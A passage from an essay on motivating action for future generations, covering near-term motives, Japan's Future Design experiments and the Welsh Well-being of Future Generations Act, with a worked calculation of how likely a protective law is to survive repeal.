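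### Does the motive have to reach a million years?

None of these appeals extends very far into the future. The person who will be 28 in 2050 is alive now, and the exercises that looked to the year 2500 covered less than five centuries. A baby born today might have grandchildren alive in 2150. After that, genetic ties weaken quickly, because a descendant ten generations away inherits on average about a thousandth of your genes. Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Joseph Chang estimated in 2004 that everyone who lived several thousand years ago and has any living descendants is an ancestor of everybody alive. By the same reasoning, an appeal to care about your family in the year 10,000 is an appeal to care about all of humanity.

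The desire to leave a legacy has a similar limit. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who score highly on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale care more than others about leaving a positive legacy. But wanting people to remember you well is a reason to act only for people who might remember you, and hardly anyone who lived 1,000 years ago is remembered today.

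A motive only has to last for as long as people need to act, even if the effects last much longer. If tourists pay to see lemurs over the next 50 years, and that keeps the lemurs alive, people in the year 500,000 can benefit even though nobody was thinking of them. Many of the most lasting harms, including extinctions, could happen soon, so people alive today often have their own reasons to prevent them.

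| Project | When people have to act | Motives people already have | Where those motives run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for pandemics | Now | Their own safety | Refuges that would help only after a near-extinction |
| Saving threatened species | Within decades | Affection, tourism, national pride | Species that few people know or like |
| Cutting carbon emissions | Within decades | Heat, storms and dirty air in their own lifetimes | Seas that go on rising after 2300 |
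| Leaving shallow coal in the ground | Whenever mining it would pay | Clean air, climate | A future fuel shortage |
| Burying nuclear waste safely | Before the tunnels close | Safety during the work | Leaks after 10,000 years |

The million-year argument is most useful for the cases in the last column. A campaigner who uses it to promote pandemic preparation is relying on a weak motive when a strong one is available.

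Near-term motives can lead people to support the wrong projects. Tourism pays to protect lemurs but not an obscure beetle, and clean air gives people a reason to switch from coal to gas but little reason to stop burning gas. A planner should first decide which projects matter most and then look for motives that support them, because starting with whatever is popular would mostly produce well-funded parks for attractive animals.

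### Speaking for people in 2060

Institutions can represent future people when people today have little motivation to act for them. In Japan, researchers led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed a method called Future Design, in which some participants in a discussion speak as if they were members of a later generation.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues tested the idea in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for the next group. Groups in which one member had the job of representing the people who would come later chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for groups without a representative. This is a much larger change than any of the letters or videos produced, and it affected what people did with money rather than how they felt. However, this was a laboratory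 game with modest payments, and the researchers had explicitly told one player to speak for the future.

In 2015, when the town of Yahaba in northern Japan was drawing up long-term plans, it asked some groups of residents to discuss the town's future as themselves and others to do so as people living in 2060. The groups speaking from 2060 tended to propose more ambitious projects and to worry less about immediate needs. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about what people proposed, not about what the town did. Estimating how much the town would have done anyway would require comparing it with similar towns that did not use the method.

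Future Design also works only for futures that people can imagine living in. A resident can picture Yahaba in 2060, when its children will be middle-aged and its water pipes will need replacing, but nobody can say much about what someone in the year 500,000 would want, except that they would probably want a living planet and no poison in the groundwater. The method is therefore best suited to choices in which the next 50 years decide what happens later, such as whether to build on the last local wetland.

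### The Welsh law

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to work towards seven national goals and to take account of the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises these bodies, reviews their work and publishes recommendations, but cannot overrule their decisions.

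Supporters of the Act often cite the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport, which would have cost more than £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, had argued against the road. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, gave the cost and the environmental damage as reasons, and a government without the Act might have decided the same way. The case shows that the commissioner can influence a debate, but a single case cannot show how much difference the law makes.

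However, in 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge the closure of a school, ruling that its duties were deliberately general. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales concluded that the Act was influencing public bodies but had not driven the system-wide change that legislators intended. Under the official guidance, bodies should look at least 10 years ahead and preferably 25, which is longer than an electoral term but far shorter than the period covered by the American rule for nuclear waste.

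The Welsh Act may have had limited effect because a body that must only consider the future can do so and then carry on as before, much like the two players who were free to ignore the vote. By contrast, a waste repository must meet its radiation limit to get a licence. Binding rules like this are hard to write for most policies, because nobody can specify a safe limit for something like road building. But legislators could apply them to a few irreversible losses, for example by forbidding any public body to approve a project that would destroy the last habitat of a species.

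Even a binding law lasts only until a later parliament repeals it. Suppose a country protects a forest that contains many species found nowhere else, and demand for the land will stay high for 80 years and then fall. With elections every five years, the law has to survive 16 parliaments. If each has a 10 per cent chance of repealing it, the law has about a 19 per cent chance of lasting that long. If requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal cuts each parliament's chance to 1 per cent, the law has an 85 per cent chance. Neither version is likely to last 10,000 years, but if the forest survives the 80 years of high demand, it may not need the law afterwards.
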